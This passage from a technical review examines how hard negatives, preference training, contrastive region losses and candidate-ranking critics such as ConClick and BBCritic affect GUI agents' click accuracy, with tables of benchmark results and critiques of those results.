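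The experiment also lacks a control for extra training. The ORPO stage goes through its data three times, and its loss is mostly the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Without a comparison run that continues ordinary fine-tuning for as long, we can't tell how much of the 5.6-point gain came from training against the wrong answers.

### Does the wrong answer have to be hard?

An older experiment on Mind2Web comes closer to separating the effect of including wrong answers from the effect of choosing difficult ones. *WEPO* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2024) used direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that measures changes in the answers' probabilities against a frozen copy of the model. It paired each target with three other elements from the page, chosen either at random or for their closeness to the target in the DOM.

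| Model | Random negatives | Nearby negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.1% | 63.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.2% | 59.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 45.4% | 48.4% |

The figures are step success rates. Llama 3 scored 55.1% with supervised fine-tuning alone. Adding random negatives raised its score by 6.0 points, and using nearby negatives instead raised it by another 2.4. Some of the 6.0 points may come from a difference in prompts, because the version with fine-tuning alone used Mind2Web's own prompt. The comparison between random and nearby negatives is cleaner, and nearby negatives improved all three models' scores by 2 to 3 points.

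WEPO's method ranks elements by how close they are to the target in the DOM, while Triton's ranks them by similarity to it, so WEPO's would rank the "Details" link in the United card above the Delta button and Triton's would do the opposite. Random negatives may have worked better here than they would on a whole page. A separate ranking model had already cut each page down to 50 promising elements and their surroundings, so even a random choice was often plausible.

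Preference pairs did less well in an experiment with screenshots. Wang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B to propose five points and then rank them. They compared supervised fine-tuning on this procedure with DPO on pairs of hits and misses, and with GRPO. The table shows accuracy on four of their eight tests.

| Test | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 35.8% | 34.2% | 53.4% |
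| OSWorld-G | 47.5% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 85.4% | 88.6% | 92.5% |
| UI-Vision, basic instructions | 20.2% | 15.9% | 25.0% |

DPO improved results on three of the eight tests and worsened them on five, while GRPO beat fine-tuning on seven. However, the two-step procedure itself lowered the untrained model's score on ScreenSpot-Pro to 29.3%, from 46.4% when the model gave a single point, so part of GRPO's gain may come from learning the procedure. The DPO pairs also included misses of any kind, not just clicks on look-alikes.

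Coordinates are awkward to use in preference pairs. The points (450, 120) and (451, 121) may both lie inside the United button, but raising the probability of one can lower the probability of the other. A pair also includes only one wrong point out of the thousands that the Delta button covers. Comparing whole regions of the screen avoids these problems.

### ConClick: comparing regions of a screenshot

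Zhang and colleagues add such a comparison to ordinary fine-tuning. A screenshot model divides the image into small patches and computes attention scores, which govern how much each patch contributes to the answer. Each attention head in each layer computes its own set of scores. ConClick takes the scores from six layers with 32 heads each and learns how to weight them to produce one score s for each patch.

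It then calculates a score S for each region, such as the box around a button:

```
S(region) = log( average of e^s over the patches in the region )
```

One high-scoring patch is enough to give a region a high score. Averaging keeps a large box from scoring higher merely because it contains more patches.

For each of the 4,292 target–distractor pairs, the candidates are the target, the recorded distractor and the high-scoring regions added during training. The listwise loss compares the target with all the other candidates. The pairwise loss compares it with only the recorded distractor and includes a margin of 0.3, so it still penalizes the model when the target scores only slightly higher.

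```
listwise  = −log( e^S(target) / sum of e^S over all candidates )
pairwise  = log( 1 + e^(0.3 + S(distractor) − S(target)) )
selection = listwise + 0.5 × pairwise
```

Suppose the United button scores 2.0, the recorded distractor, the Delta button, scores 1.5, and two other buttons score 1.0 and 0.5:

```
sum of e^S     = 7.39 + 4.48 + 2.72 + 1.65 = 16.24
target's share = 7.39 / 16.24              = 0.455
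listwise       = −log 0.455                = 0.79
pairwise       = log(1 + e^(−0.2))         = 0.60
selection      = 0.79 + 0.5 × 0.60         = 1.09
```

The listwise loss pushes down the Delta button's score with a strength of 0.28, and the other two with 0.17 and 0.10. Adding the pairwise loss raises the push on the Delta button, the recorded distractor, to 0.50, nearly twice what it gets from the listwise loss alone.

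For examples with a recorded distractor, training adds a tenth of the selection loss to the usual coordinate loss. The other 4,292 examples use only the coordinate loss.

The model still chooses its click by writing coordinates, without using the region scores. The comparison can improve those coordinates only because both depend on the same attention weights. Only ReClick, a method Zhang and colleagues add to take a second look at the screenshot, uses the region scores directly.

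### Where ConClick's gain comes from

ConClick raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy on three benchmarks from 67.25% to 74.17%. The ablation adds the parts of the method one at a time. The table's background column covers all answers that were neither hits nor wrong elements, so it may include a few without a usable point.

| Training | Accuracy | Wrong element | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.25% | 25.91% | 6.84% |
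| Random examples, coordinate loss | 70.67% | 24.29% | 5.04% |
| Selected examples, coordinate loss | 71.99% | 23.82% | 4.19% |
| Selected examples, with listwise loss | 73.42% | 23.44% | 3.14% |
| Selected examples, with pairwise loss | 73.18% | 23.57% | 3.25% |
| Selected examples, with both | 74.17% | 22.50% | 3.33% |

Almost half of the gain, 3.42 points, came from fine-tuning on random examples. Replacing these with the selected examples added 1.32 points, and the two contrastive losses added the remaining 2.18. Some of the 3.42 points may not reflect learning about interfaces, because the untrained model used its standard computer-use prompt and gave coordinates in pixels, while the trained versions used a different prompt and a scale from 0 to 1,000.

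#### Wrong elements and background clicks

Accuracy rose by 6.92 points, but the element error rate fell by only 3.41 points. The other 3.51 points came from fewer background clicks. The share from each source varies by benchmark. One of the benchmarks, MMBench-GUI L2, contains instructions for computers, phones and websites.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fewer wrong elements | Fewer background clicks |
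|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 54.71% | 66.03% | 3.54 points | 7.78 points |
| OSWorld-G | 63.33% | 70.20% | 5.10 points | 1.77 points |
| MMBench-GUI L2 | 83.72% | 86.28% | 1.58 points | 0.98 points |
| Average | 67.25% | 74.17% | 3.41 points | 3.51 points |

On ScreenSpot-Pro, where ConClick gained most, more than two-thirds of the improvement came from fewer background clicks. That benchmark has very small targets, so better aim is a likely explanation. These are net changes, so some background clicks may have moved onto wrong elements while some wrong-element clicks moved onto their targets.

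Fewer wrong-element clicks made up 61% of the accuracy gain from the two contrastive losses, a larger share than for the rest of the training. The losses account for 1.32 of the 3.41 points by which element errors fell. Together they removed 61 wrong-element clicks from 5,685 test items. But when Zhang and colleagues used either loss alone, at least 70% of its gain came from fewer background clicks. The two losses may work better together, or the difference may be noise, since the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

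Another measure of discrimination is the percentage of clicks on any element that were on the target. Based on the averages in the ablation table, this percentage rose from 72.2% to 76.7%. The contrastive losses contributed about 1.6 of those 4.5 points, and ordinary fine-tuning contributed most of the rest.

ConClick therefore improved the model's choice between elements, but by much less than the headline gain of 6.92 points. Some of this smaller improvement may come from better aim, because a click that misses the target and lands on the neighbouring icon also counts as a wrong element. The benchmarks don't test whether the model was clicking the first match, which would require identical labels in balanced positions.

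#### Other models, attention and web pages

The same losses helped two other models less, adding 0.92 points to InternVL3.5-8B and 0.97 to Qwen3-VL-30B, compared with 2.18 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Zhang and colleagues don't give element error rates for these runs, so we can't tell which kind of mistake became rarer.

In examples that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong and ConClick got right, the model's attention had shifted from the distractor towards the target. This is weak evidence, because the training directly rewards such a shift and the comparison includes only examples where the click improved.

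The most worrying result for web agents is on the web part of MMBench-GUI L2, where ConClick scored below the untrained model on both basic instructions (95.81% versus 96.45%) and advanced ones (77.60% versus 80.19%). But accuracy on the advanced macOS instructions rose from 68.79% to 78.61%. The web drops are small and may be noise, but they don't show up in the overall average.

### Choosing a method

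The choice of training method depends more on the form of the model's answer than on the kind of page. If the model answers with an element number, preference training is the natural choice because each wrong number identifies one wrong element. This applies to page code and should also apply to screenshots with numbered boxes, although none of these experiments tested that combination. ORPO is simpler to run than DPO because it doesn't need a frozen copy of the model. The pairs can combine mined look-alikes with the model's own mistakes, which would include the Delta button in the loss even if the model rarely chooses it.

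If the model answers with coordinates, ConClick's region comparison is a better fit. This method needs boxes around the target and distractors, and an open model, because the developer has to read and train the attention scores. Most of the benefit on Qwen3-VL-8B came from plain fine-tuning on about 8,600 examples, so a developer should try that first and use the result as the baseline for anything more complicated.

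GRPO works with either kind of answer and needs only a program that can check it. GTA1, which was trained with a similar reward for clicks inside the target, also did much better on relational instructions than the model it started from. GRPO suits mistakes the model makes only some of the time. If the model gets an instruction wrong in every sample, the developer can first use preference training with the recorded answer, then return to GRPO once the right answer begins to appear.

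Some settings matter less than they seem to. Changing ConClick's margin from 0.1 to 0.5 moved validation accuracy only between 72.18% and 73.22%.

### What to log during training

The overall loss can fall for reasons that have nothing to do with telling the target from a distractor. A useful log records the following on pages that the training doesn't use:

- **The probabilities of the target and its strongest distractor, separately.** A ratio can improve while the target itself becomes less likely. If the probabilities go from 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.2 and 0.1, the ratio rises from 1.3 to 2, but the model now gives most of its probability to other elements.
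- **The shares of clicks that hit the target, a wrong element and the background.** For a model that can answer "None", wrongful refusals need their own count. Without these figures, better aim or fewer refusals can look like better discrimination.
- **Element accuracy and operation accuracy.** Triton's step success rate combines them, which makes it hard to tell what ORPO improved.
- **Accuracy when the target is the first match and when it isn't.** If both rise but the gap stays the same, the model has improved without losing the shortcut. For preference pairs, it also helps to record how often the wrong answer comes before the target on the page.
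- **The share of GRPO groups in which every answer has the same reward.** Groups that are all right show that the examples have become too easy. Yuan and colleagues remove items that the model answers correctly in all eight trial samples before training starts. Groups that are all wrong point to confident mistakes or faulty labels, and someone should look at them before discarding them.
- **Whether the target is still in the input.** In one WEPO test, the ranking model kept only ten elements per page, and the step success rate was 46.5% to 55.0%. When the developers made sure that the target was among the ten, it rose to between 85% and 89%. Triton's ORPO stage has a similar risk, since its limit for the prompt is 4,096 tokens, half the sequence limit during fine-tuning. If the program cuts off a long results page before the United card, no loss can teach the model to choose it.

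## Using a second model or a second look to compare candidates

A developer can also leave the clicking model unchanged and correct its choice while the agent runs. The program collects several candidate clicks, a judge scores them, and the agent carries out the one with the highest score. The judge can be a second model, called a critic, or the clicking model on a second look. On the flight page, the candidates might be the United and Delta buttons, and for each one the judge only has to decide whether that button selects the United flight.

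Two rates determine the result:

```
accuracy = coverage × selection
```

Coverage is the share of pages where the target is among the candidates, and selection is the share of those pages where the judge picks it. If a model clicks the right button in 30% of attempts, eight independent attempts will include it at least once 94% of the time. But picking from a few candidates isn't always easier than searching. In Jahin and Parvez's test, marking the candidates helped GPT-5 far more than it helped Claude Opus 4.7.

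### How BBCritic scores a candidate

*Beyond Binary* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BBCritic, a critic built from Qwen2.5-VL in sizes of 3 and 7 billion parameters. It produces two embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent meaning. One encodes the instruction and the screenshot. The other encodes a candidate action and the same screenshot, with a red circle where the click would land. The candidate's score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is highest when they point in the same direction. The United and Delta candidates differ only in where the circle is, so the second embedding has to capture the airline's name near it.

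The critic learns from recorded phone tasks in two stages, with about 190,000 examples in each. In the first stage, the recorded action is the right answer and every other element that OmniParser-v2 finds on the screen is a negative, which gives about 58 negatives per example. In the second, Qwen2.5-VL-7B attempts each step 64 times, and the attempts that differ from the recording become hard negatives, which gives about 25 per example.

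In the first stage, the first match is automatically among the negatives whenever it isn't the target, but this doesn't balance data in which the target is usually the first match.

### Why the loss concentrates on look-alikes

Earlier critics learned to label each action as correct or wrong. BBCritic uses the InfoNCE loss, which compares the target with all its negatives at once and has the same form as ConClick's listwise loss. Let s be a candidate's cosine similarity divided by 0.02, a setting called the temperature. For a target t and wrong candidates k:

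```
loss           = −log( e^s_t / (e^s_t + sum of e^s_k) )
               = −s_t + log( e^s_t + sum of e^s_k )
d(loss)/d(s_k) = e^s_k / (e^s_t + sum of e^s_k) = P_k
```

The downward push on a wrong candidate is P_k, its share of the total. It depends on every other score. Binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for labelling, treats each wrong candidate alone:

```
loss           = −log( 1 − σ(s_k) )
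d(loss)/d(s_k) = σ(s_k)
```

Suppose the Delta button scores 1 and 57 unrelated elements each score −3. The table shows the downward pushes for three possible scores of the United button.

| United's score | InfoNCE, Delta | InfoNCE, other 57 combined | Binary, Delta | Binary, other 57 combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 2.70 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 2.70 |
| 6 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.73 | 2.70 |

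InfoNCE pushes the Delta button down about 55 times as hard as any single unrelated element. The binary loss pushes it down about 15 times as hard here, so Sun and colleagues overstate the difference when they write that the binary loss suppresses all negatives equally. Unrelated elements still account for most of the binary loss's total push, because there are so many of them. The binary loss also keeps pushing Delta down after United is safely ahead, when InfoNCE has almost stopped.

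The low temperature sharpens this focus. If one wrong candidate's cosine similarity is 0.1 higher than another's, training pushes it away e^5, or about 150, times as strongly.

To compare the losses directly, Sun and colleagues trained the smaller critic on first-stage data with 2 to 16 negatives per example. As the number of negatives increased, the share of correct steps rose from 65.6% to 66.4% with InfoNCE but fell from 54.4% to 50.8% with the binary loss. At 16 negatives, the critic trained with the binary loss gave wrong actions higher average scores than right ones. Most of the gap between the losses was already present with two negatives, so crowding by easy negatives explains only part of it.

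### What BBCritic adds to an agent

In the main tests, the clicking model produced eight candidates for each step and BBCritic chose one. The table gives the share of correct steps on AndroidControl (with high-level instructions) and GUI Odyssey, two collections of phone tasks, and the share of completed tasks on AndroidWorld, which runs live apps.

| Clicking model and test | Alone | With BBCritic 3B | With BBCritic 7B |
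|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, AndroidControl | 57.9% | 66.5% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, GUI Odyssey | 47.2% | 62.3% | 62.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 7B, AndroidControl | 56.6% | 69.2% | 70.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 7B, GUI Odyssey | 50.5% | 64.5% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, AndroidWorld | 25.5% | 29.8% | 30.2% |

The critic trained on other examples from the first two collections, which makes those tests easier for it. It also helped on web and desktop screenshots, although it had trained only on phone data. On AndroidWorld, a binary critic called GUI-Critic-R1 reached 29.4%. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks, so the larger BBCritic's lead is about one task.

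BBCritic takes 1.6 to 2.2 seconds per step on one GPU, compared with 5.9 seconds for Qwen2.5-VL-7B when it writes out its reasoning as a judge.

#### The ranking benchmark

Sun and colleagues also made BBBench, which has 18,192 candidate actions on 591 phone screens. Three people sorted each action into one of four levels and replayed the disputed ones in an emulator. For the task "Buy a solid black sweater", tapping "Buy Now" is optimal, and "Add to Cart" is suboptimal because it works but takes longer. The cart icon is a distractor, and "Back" is unrelated.

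The table shows how often each critic scored the better of two actions higher when the actions came from neighbouring levels. Guessing would give 50%. The last column is a ranking score out of 100, which is higher when a critic puts the best actions near the top.

| Critic | Optimal over suboptimal | Suboptimal over distractor | Distractor over unrelated | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 59.8% | 75.0% | 84.5 |
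| BBCritic 7B | 78.7% | 52.7% | 74.1% | 83.2 |
| BBCritic 3B | 81.0% | 51.2% | 66.1% | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 74.3% | 46.9% | 57.6% | 77.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.7% | 62.5% | 71.4% | 72.6 |
| GAIA (binary critic) | 77.2% | 45.7% | 55.3% | 63.5 |

BBCritic ranks actions much better than GAIA, but it barely beats guessing at separating suboptimal actions, which work, from distractors, which don't. The paper presents BBCritic as a remedy for this confusion. The flight page needs a different comparison, between the optimal United button and the Delta distractor, and the benchmark doesn't give a separate score for optimal actions against distractors.

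#### What the ablations show

The smaller critic's score on AndroidControl fell from 66.5% to 64.3% without the first training stage and to 61.3% without the second. This suggests that plausible wrong actions matter more than broad coverage of the page. But the comparison of losses used only first-stage data and still reached 66.4%, which is hard to reconcile with the 61.3% score without the second stage.

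A cleaner test started from the same first-stage critic and added 16 hard negatives per example from one of two sources. Negatives from Qwen's mistaken attempts gave 66.2%, while the page elements that the critic ranked highest gave 60.5%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the page elements added little because the critic had already trained on them. Some may also have been valid alternatives or parts of the target.

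More data made little difference to the ranking score, which was 70.3 with a quarter of the AndroidControl data and 70.5 with all of it. Another table in the paper gives 80.5 for a similar critic, so these absolute values are uncertain.

### When a different action is still valid

BBCritic's second stage treats every action that differs from the recording as wrong, so clicking a flight number would become a hard negative even if it did the same thing as clicking "Select". Such cases seem common, since BBBench has nearly four optimal or suboptimal actions per screen. That figure probably overstates the problem, because BBBench comes from a collection chosen for its multiple valid actions and can count two points on one button separately.

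Sun and colleagues argue that InfoNCE tolerates these errors because it stops pushing down the negatives once the recorded action scores well above them. However, a good critic gives a valid alternative a high score, and InfoNCE pushes hardest on the highest-scoring negatives. If the flight number and the "Select" button score equally and everything else scores far lower, the flight number gets a push of 0.5, which is nearly all of the push on the negatives. This focus on high-scoring negatives helps with real look-alikes, but it also magnifies this kind of labelling error.

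BBCritic held up much better than a binary critic when labels were flipped at random, but this doesn't show how well it handles mislabelled alternatives, because random flips fall mostly on easy elements and mislabelled alternatives are concentrated among the hardest. Such labels could explain why BBCritic can't separate suboptimal actions from distractors. However, several general models also perform close to chance on this task, so the distinction may simply be difficult. Reviewing the second-stage negatives with another model, as Zhang and colleagues do for ConClick's pairs, would show how much the labels matter.

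### A judge trained on swapped boxes

*An Efficient Training Pipeline for Reasoning Graphical User Interface Agents* (November 2025) describes a simpler judge, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that answers whether a box on a screenshot matches an instruction. Half of its training examples keep the original box, and the other half replace it with the box of another annotated element from the same screenshot, so the judge can't succeed by recognising the page alone.

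Its developers used it to filter synthetic training data, not to choose clicks, but the task is nearly the same. On ScreenSpot, a benchmark of clean, human-written instructions, it had an F1 score of 93.8, compared with 76.2 for the untrained model. F1 accounts for both missed and false matches. On OSWorld-G, the scores were 71.8 and 65.7, respectively.

The OSWorld-G result is weaker than it looks. The published precision and recall columns appear to be swapped, because only swapping them back fits the stated 71.5% share of wrong pairs. If so, the judge accepted 87% of the right boxes but also about a third of the wrong ones, so only 53% of the boxes it accepted were right. Its overall accuracy was 73.1%, barely above the 71.5% it would have scored by answering "no" every time. An agent that clicked the first box this judge accepted would often click a distractor, so it would need to rank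 the candidates by the judge's confidence in each answer.

### ReClick: the same model looks again

ReClick, which Zhang and colleagues add to ConClick, needs no second model. It works in four steps:

1. The model clicks once on the full screenshot.
2. The region scores learned in training pick two of four large, overlapping crops that together cover the page. A third, smaller crop surrounds the first click.
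3. The program doubles the size of each crop, and the model clicks once in each. This gives four candidates.
4. The program compares the candidates by cross-view support and spatial agreement, and keeps the one with the highest combined score.

Cross-view support measures the probability the model assigns to a candidate's coordinates in the other views that contain it. It excludes the view that produced the candidate, so that view's own prediction doesn't count as support. Spatial agreement is higher for candidates close to the others. If three clicks land on the United button and one on the Delta button, the United clicks score higher, regardless of which button is correct.

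ReClick raised ConClick's average accuracy by 2.96 points, from 74.17% to 77.13%. Accuracy rose by 6.33 points on ScreenSpot-Pro, 1.57 on OSWorld-G and 1.00 on MMBench-GUI L2. About two-thirds of the average gain came from fewer clicks on wrong elements, a larger share than in the gain from ConClick's training. ReClick needs up to four passes over image input instead of one, and it also has to score the candidates.

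The extra views matter more than the scoring rule. Removing the two large crops lowered accuracy to 74.12%, which erased the whole gain. Removing cross-view support lowered accuracy by only 0.57 points, and removing spatial agreement lowered it by 0.17.

Cropping could backfire on a results page. Suppose a wide flight card has "United" at the far left and "Select" at the far right. The enlarged crop around the first click spans only 40% of the page's width, so it would show the button without the airline needed to identify it.

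### Other run-time methods

Zooming doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues also applied two earlier methods to the trained ConClick model. MVP, which finds the densest cluster of clicks from several crops, averaged 75.7% on the three benchmarks. ZoomClick, which zooms in by stages, averaged 72.3%, worse than a single click on the full screenshot.

*MHVF* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model to propose and judge clicks. The model samples several clicks and looks again at a magnified crop around each. The method then draws a red ring on each new candidate and asks the model whether the ringed element fits the instruction. The candidate's score is the gap between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The method then searches the region around the best candidate once more.

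On Mind2Web, this method raised the score of UI-Venus, a model trained for grounding, from 75.7% to 80.0%. A single zoomed second look reached 78.3% with about a fifth of the image input. Judging candidates by their Yes–No score instead of the probability the model assigned to its first proposals added only 0.8 points before the extra search. The method lowered GTA1's score from 76.1% to 75.2%.

*BAMI*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, makes the model offer alternatives by covering its first choice on the screenshot and prompting it again. A second model then selects from the two or three results. With zooming and GPT-5 as the selector, TianXi-Action's score on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 51.9% to 57.8%. Selection alone raised it to 54.3%. The researchers had examined 50 of the model's errors and attributed 27 to similar regions or misleading meanings, the kind of mistake that selection is supposed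 to fix.

Covering the model's earlier choices only partly helps against the first-match shortcut. Once the first "Select" button is covered, a model with the shortcut would click the second, then the third. If the method collects only three candidates, they would not include the button on a United card in fifth place.

In *Learning from Reliable Negatives*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) change the model's weights using unlabeled test pages. The model answers 16 times, and the answer with the most confident coordinates serves as an anchor. Training then makes answers far from the anchor less likely, without rewarding those close to it. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 24.9% to 33.8%, compared with 32.7% when answers near the anchor were also rewarded.

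More than 95% of these negatives were in fact wrong, because most of a screen is not the target. But if the model confidently takes a shortcut and the anchor is the first "Select" button, a rare correct click on a United card further down counts as a mistake, and training makes such clicks rarer. Liu and colleagues found that wrong anchors stayed far from the target throughout training, so the method doesn't correct them by itself.

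### When a second look can't help

A judge can't choose the right target if it isn't among the candidates. Chen and colleagues measured search and judging errors separately for UI-Venus on Mind2Web. After both rounds of search, 84.2% of the examples had a correct candidate, and the final click was right in 80.0%. The search therefore missed the target in 15.8% of examples, while the judge passed over a correct candidate in 4.2%, so better search could have raised accuracy more than better judging.

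When the shortcut is strong, sampling is a poor way to search because the right click may not appear in any attempt. GRPO has the same problem. If the page code is available, the program can instead list every "Select" button as a candidate, which includes the target even if the model would rarely choose it. An agent that works from screenshots would have to scroll first to find all the buttons.

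A judge that relies on the same shortcut as the agent may confirm the wrong click. This risk is greatest when one model both chooses and judges the click, as in ReClick and MHVF, but a separate critic doesn't remove it. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested often chose the same distractor, and BBCritic comes from the same Qwen2.5-VL family as both models it judged in the phone tests.

Before relying on the judge, developers can test it on the pages with reordered cards from the earlier protocol. For each card order, they mark each "Select" button in turn and record the judge's score. The United button should outscore the others wherever its card appears. If its lead shrinks as the card moves down the page, the judge is also using position. If the judge picks from numbered candidates, developers need to shuffle the numbers too.

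## Whether the gains hold on websites the model has not seen

An agent in everyday use will encounter many websites that were not in its training data. A model that has only learned where one airline puts its buttons may do no better on another airline's site than it did before training. So far, models trained with hard negatives have kept most of their gains on saved pages from unfamiliar websites. It is much less clear how much of the gain comes from the hard negatives, or whether it would carry over to live websites.

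### Mind2Web's three tests

Most of the evidence comes from *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023), which divides its test tasks into three groups to measure how far a model's skill extends beyond its training sites. If the training data included bookings on United's website, for example, the first group might include a different booking on the same site, and the second a booking on JetBlue's. The third group covers whole subject areas, or domains, that are missing from the training data, so it might include scheduling a driving test.

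| Test | Usual name | Tasks | Websites | Actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks on familiar sites | Cross-task | 177 | 64 | 7.6 |
| New sites in familiar domains | Cross-website | 142 | 10 | 7.2 |
| New domains | Cross-domain | 694 | 53 | 5.9 |

These are Peng and colleagues' counts. The original release had more test tasks (252, 177 and 912). In all three tests, the model receives the correct earlier actions at every step, so a mistake doesn't affect the steps after it.

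The "new" sites were left out of the fine-tuning, but the underlying language model may well have read pages from them before, because Deng and colleagues chose popular American websites. The familiar-site test overlaps with the training set, which is why *AdaptAgent* (Verma, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) amended it.

Early models did much worse on unfamiliar sites. The best model in Deng and colleagues' 2023 study got 52.0% of steps right on familiar sites, 38.9% on new sites and 39.6% in new domains. Because new domains were no harder than new sites, they concluded that the difficulty comes mainly from differences in how sites are designed and how they work, not from their subject matter.

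### Triton's gains by test

The table gives Triton's step success rate at each stage, with the gain over the previous row in brackets.

| Training | Familiar sites | New sites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mind2Web data | 38.8% | 33.8% | 36.3% |
| With mined negatives and no-target examples | 45.6% (+6.8) | 38.6% (+4.8) | 41.9% (+5.6) |
| With synthetic pages as well | 53.1% (+7.5) | 45.0% (+6.4) | 45.2% (+3.3) |
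| After ORPO | 55.5% (+2.4) | 51.0% (+6.0) | 53.1% (+7.9) |
| After GRPO | 60.2% (+4.7) | 52.1% (+1.1) | 58.2% (+5.1) |

Between the first and last rows, the score rose by 21.4 points on familiar sites, 18.3 on new sites and 21.9 in new domains. The training as a whole helped about as much on unfamiliar sites as on familiar ones.

The three tests differ in difficulty even for a model without this training. GPT-4.5 scored 44.6% on familiar sites, 40.2% on new sites (4.4 points lower) and 42.5% in new domains (2.1 points lower). Triton's gaps after ORPO were almost the same, at 4.5 and 2.4 points. Before ORPO they were 8.1 and 7.9 points, which suggests that the fine-tuned model had an extra advantage on familiar sites and that ORPO removed most of it.

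#### Synthetic pages

Peng and colleagues added synthetic pages to prepare the model for unfamiliar layouts, and they present the 3.3-point gain in new domains as evidence that this worked. But the gain on familiar sites was more than twice as large, so the pages may have taught the model general skills, such as reading HTML, that help on any site.

How these tasks were created could also affect the first-match shortcut. A program picks an operable element at random from each page, and a language model writes an instruction for it, such as "Select the flight that has the shortest duration among the options." Picking at random spreads the targets over the page, whereas people's recorded clicks may favour the top.

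A second model then has to find the same element from the instruction and the page code. About 290,000 of more than 500,000 tasks passed this check, and people approved 96% of a sample of 200. The check removes unclear instructions, but it could also bring back a position bias. If the second model tended to click the first match, it would pass more of the tasks in which the first match is right. Peng and colleagues don't report where on the page the remaining targets are.

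The synthetic pages helped less on the paper's composite score, which averages element accuracy with a score for the operation. Adding them barely changed the composite score on familiar sites (64.8 to 65.5) or new sites (57.7 to 57.8), and lowered it in new domains (59.8 to 58.2). The step success rate, which counts only steps that are completely right, still rose. That can happen if element and operation errors fall on the same steps more often, so the higher rate doesn't show that the model became better at choosing elements.

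#### Training on the model's own errors

ORPO's gains follow the opposite pattern, largest in new domains and smallest on familiar sites. At this stage, the model trains against wrong answers it produced itself. Those answers may reflect general habits more than the details of particular sites, which would explain why correcting them helps elsewhere. Peng and colleagues don't analyse the errors, so this is only a guess.

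Two of the ORPO step success rates are slightly higher than the element accuracies that should cap them, at 53.1% against 52.8% in new domains and 51.0% against 50.8% on new sites. This is probably because these element accuracies count every step equally, while Mind2Web's step success rate is usually averaged over tasks. The paper also reports element accuracy averaged over tasks, and the step success rates do not exceed those figures.

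| Element accuracy, averaged over tasks | Familiar sites | New sites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 56.5% | 49.2% | 50.1% |
| After ORPO | 58.1% | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| After GRPO | 62.6% | 57.9% | 60.7% |

If this explanation is right, about half of ORPO's gain in new domains (4.1 of 7.9 points) came from choosing the right element more often, and the rest came from fewer wrong operations on correctly chosen elements. GRPO, which also trains on the model's own answers, raised element accuracy by 4.5 points on familiar sites, 5.5 on new sites and 6.5 in new domains. Both stages therefore improved element choice most on the least familiar sites, which is the best sign in the Triton results that better discrimination carries over to new sites.

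### Problems with the Triton figures

Triton's three test results average 56.8%, but its headline score is 58.7%. Weighting the tests by their number of tasks doesn't produce 58.7% either. In the earlier rows, the overall figure is within 0.2 points of the average.

The most doubtful figure is GRPO's 52.1% step success rate on new sites, which may be a misprint. GRPO raised both element accuracy and the operation score there by more than five points, but raised the step success rate by only 1.1. If the correct figure were 57.7%, the average would be 58.7% and GRPO's gain in step success on new sites would be 6.7 points.

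The row for the untrained model also contains an error. It gives a step success rate of 27.9% on new sites but an element accuracy of 23.1%, and neither way of averaging explains the mismatch. A step success rate of about 12% would fit the model's overall score. The amount of synthetic data is also uncertain. The paper usually gives it as 290,000 examples, but describes the full set as about 29,000 in the experiment that varies its size.

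Peng and colleagues describe the results in the table comparing training stages as coming from Mind2Web's "development set", but the table's last rows match the main test results exactly, and the paper lists no development set among Mind2Web's parts. If they used the test pages to choose settings such as 20 negatives per step, the scores may be higher than the model would get on websites that played no part in those choices.

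Even if every number is correct, the gains in the second row can't be credited to hard negatives alone, because that step also added the no-target examples and far more training data.

The comparison with other models is of little use for judging today's agents. The commercial models, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 4.5, are old, and they are general models that weren't trained specifically on Mind2Web. The comparison also leaves out earlier models that were. One of them, the WEPO version of Llama 3 8B, scored 63.5% in 2024, above Triton's 58.7%, although the two scores aren't fully comparable because WEPO works from shortened pages.

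### Nearby and random negatives on new sites

WEPO's comparison of random and nearby negatives gives cleaner evidence. The table lists Liu and colleagues' results for each test and shows how many points higher the step success rate was with nearby negatives than with random ones.

| Model | Familiar sites | New sites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +3.6 | +1.6 | +1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | +3.1 | +1.9 | +1.8 |
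| Gemma 2B | +2.7 | +1.8 | +4.4 |

Nearby negatives did better in all nine comparisons, so some of their benefit carries over to unfamiliar sites. The benefit on new sites was roughly half to two-thirds of that on familiar ones. This gain is only about 20 extra correct steps per model across ten websites, and all three models were tested on the same pages, so one site with an unusual design could account for much of it.

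Random negatives also helped on unfamiliar sites. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, they raised Llama 3's score by 6.4 points on familiar sites, 6.7 on new sites and 4.9 in new domains, though the difference in prompts may explain part of these gains.

Unfamiliar sites also cause errors before the model chooses an element. WEPO shortlists elements with the ranking model from the Mind2Web study. In that study, Deng and colleagues found that the shortlist of 50 included the target 88.9% of the time on familiar sites, 85.3% on new sites, and 85.7% in new domains.

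When Liu and colleagues kept only ten candidates, Llama 3's step success rate was 8.5 points lower on new sites than on familiar ones. The gap shrank to 3.3 points when they made sure the target was among the ten. Much of the apparent failure to generalise therefore came from the target being missing from the candidates, rather than from the model confusing it with another button.

### From phone apps to web pages

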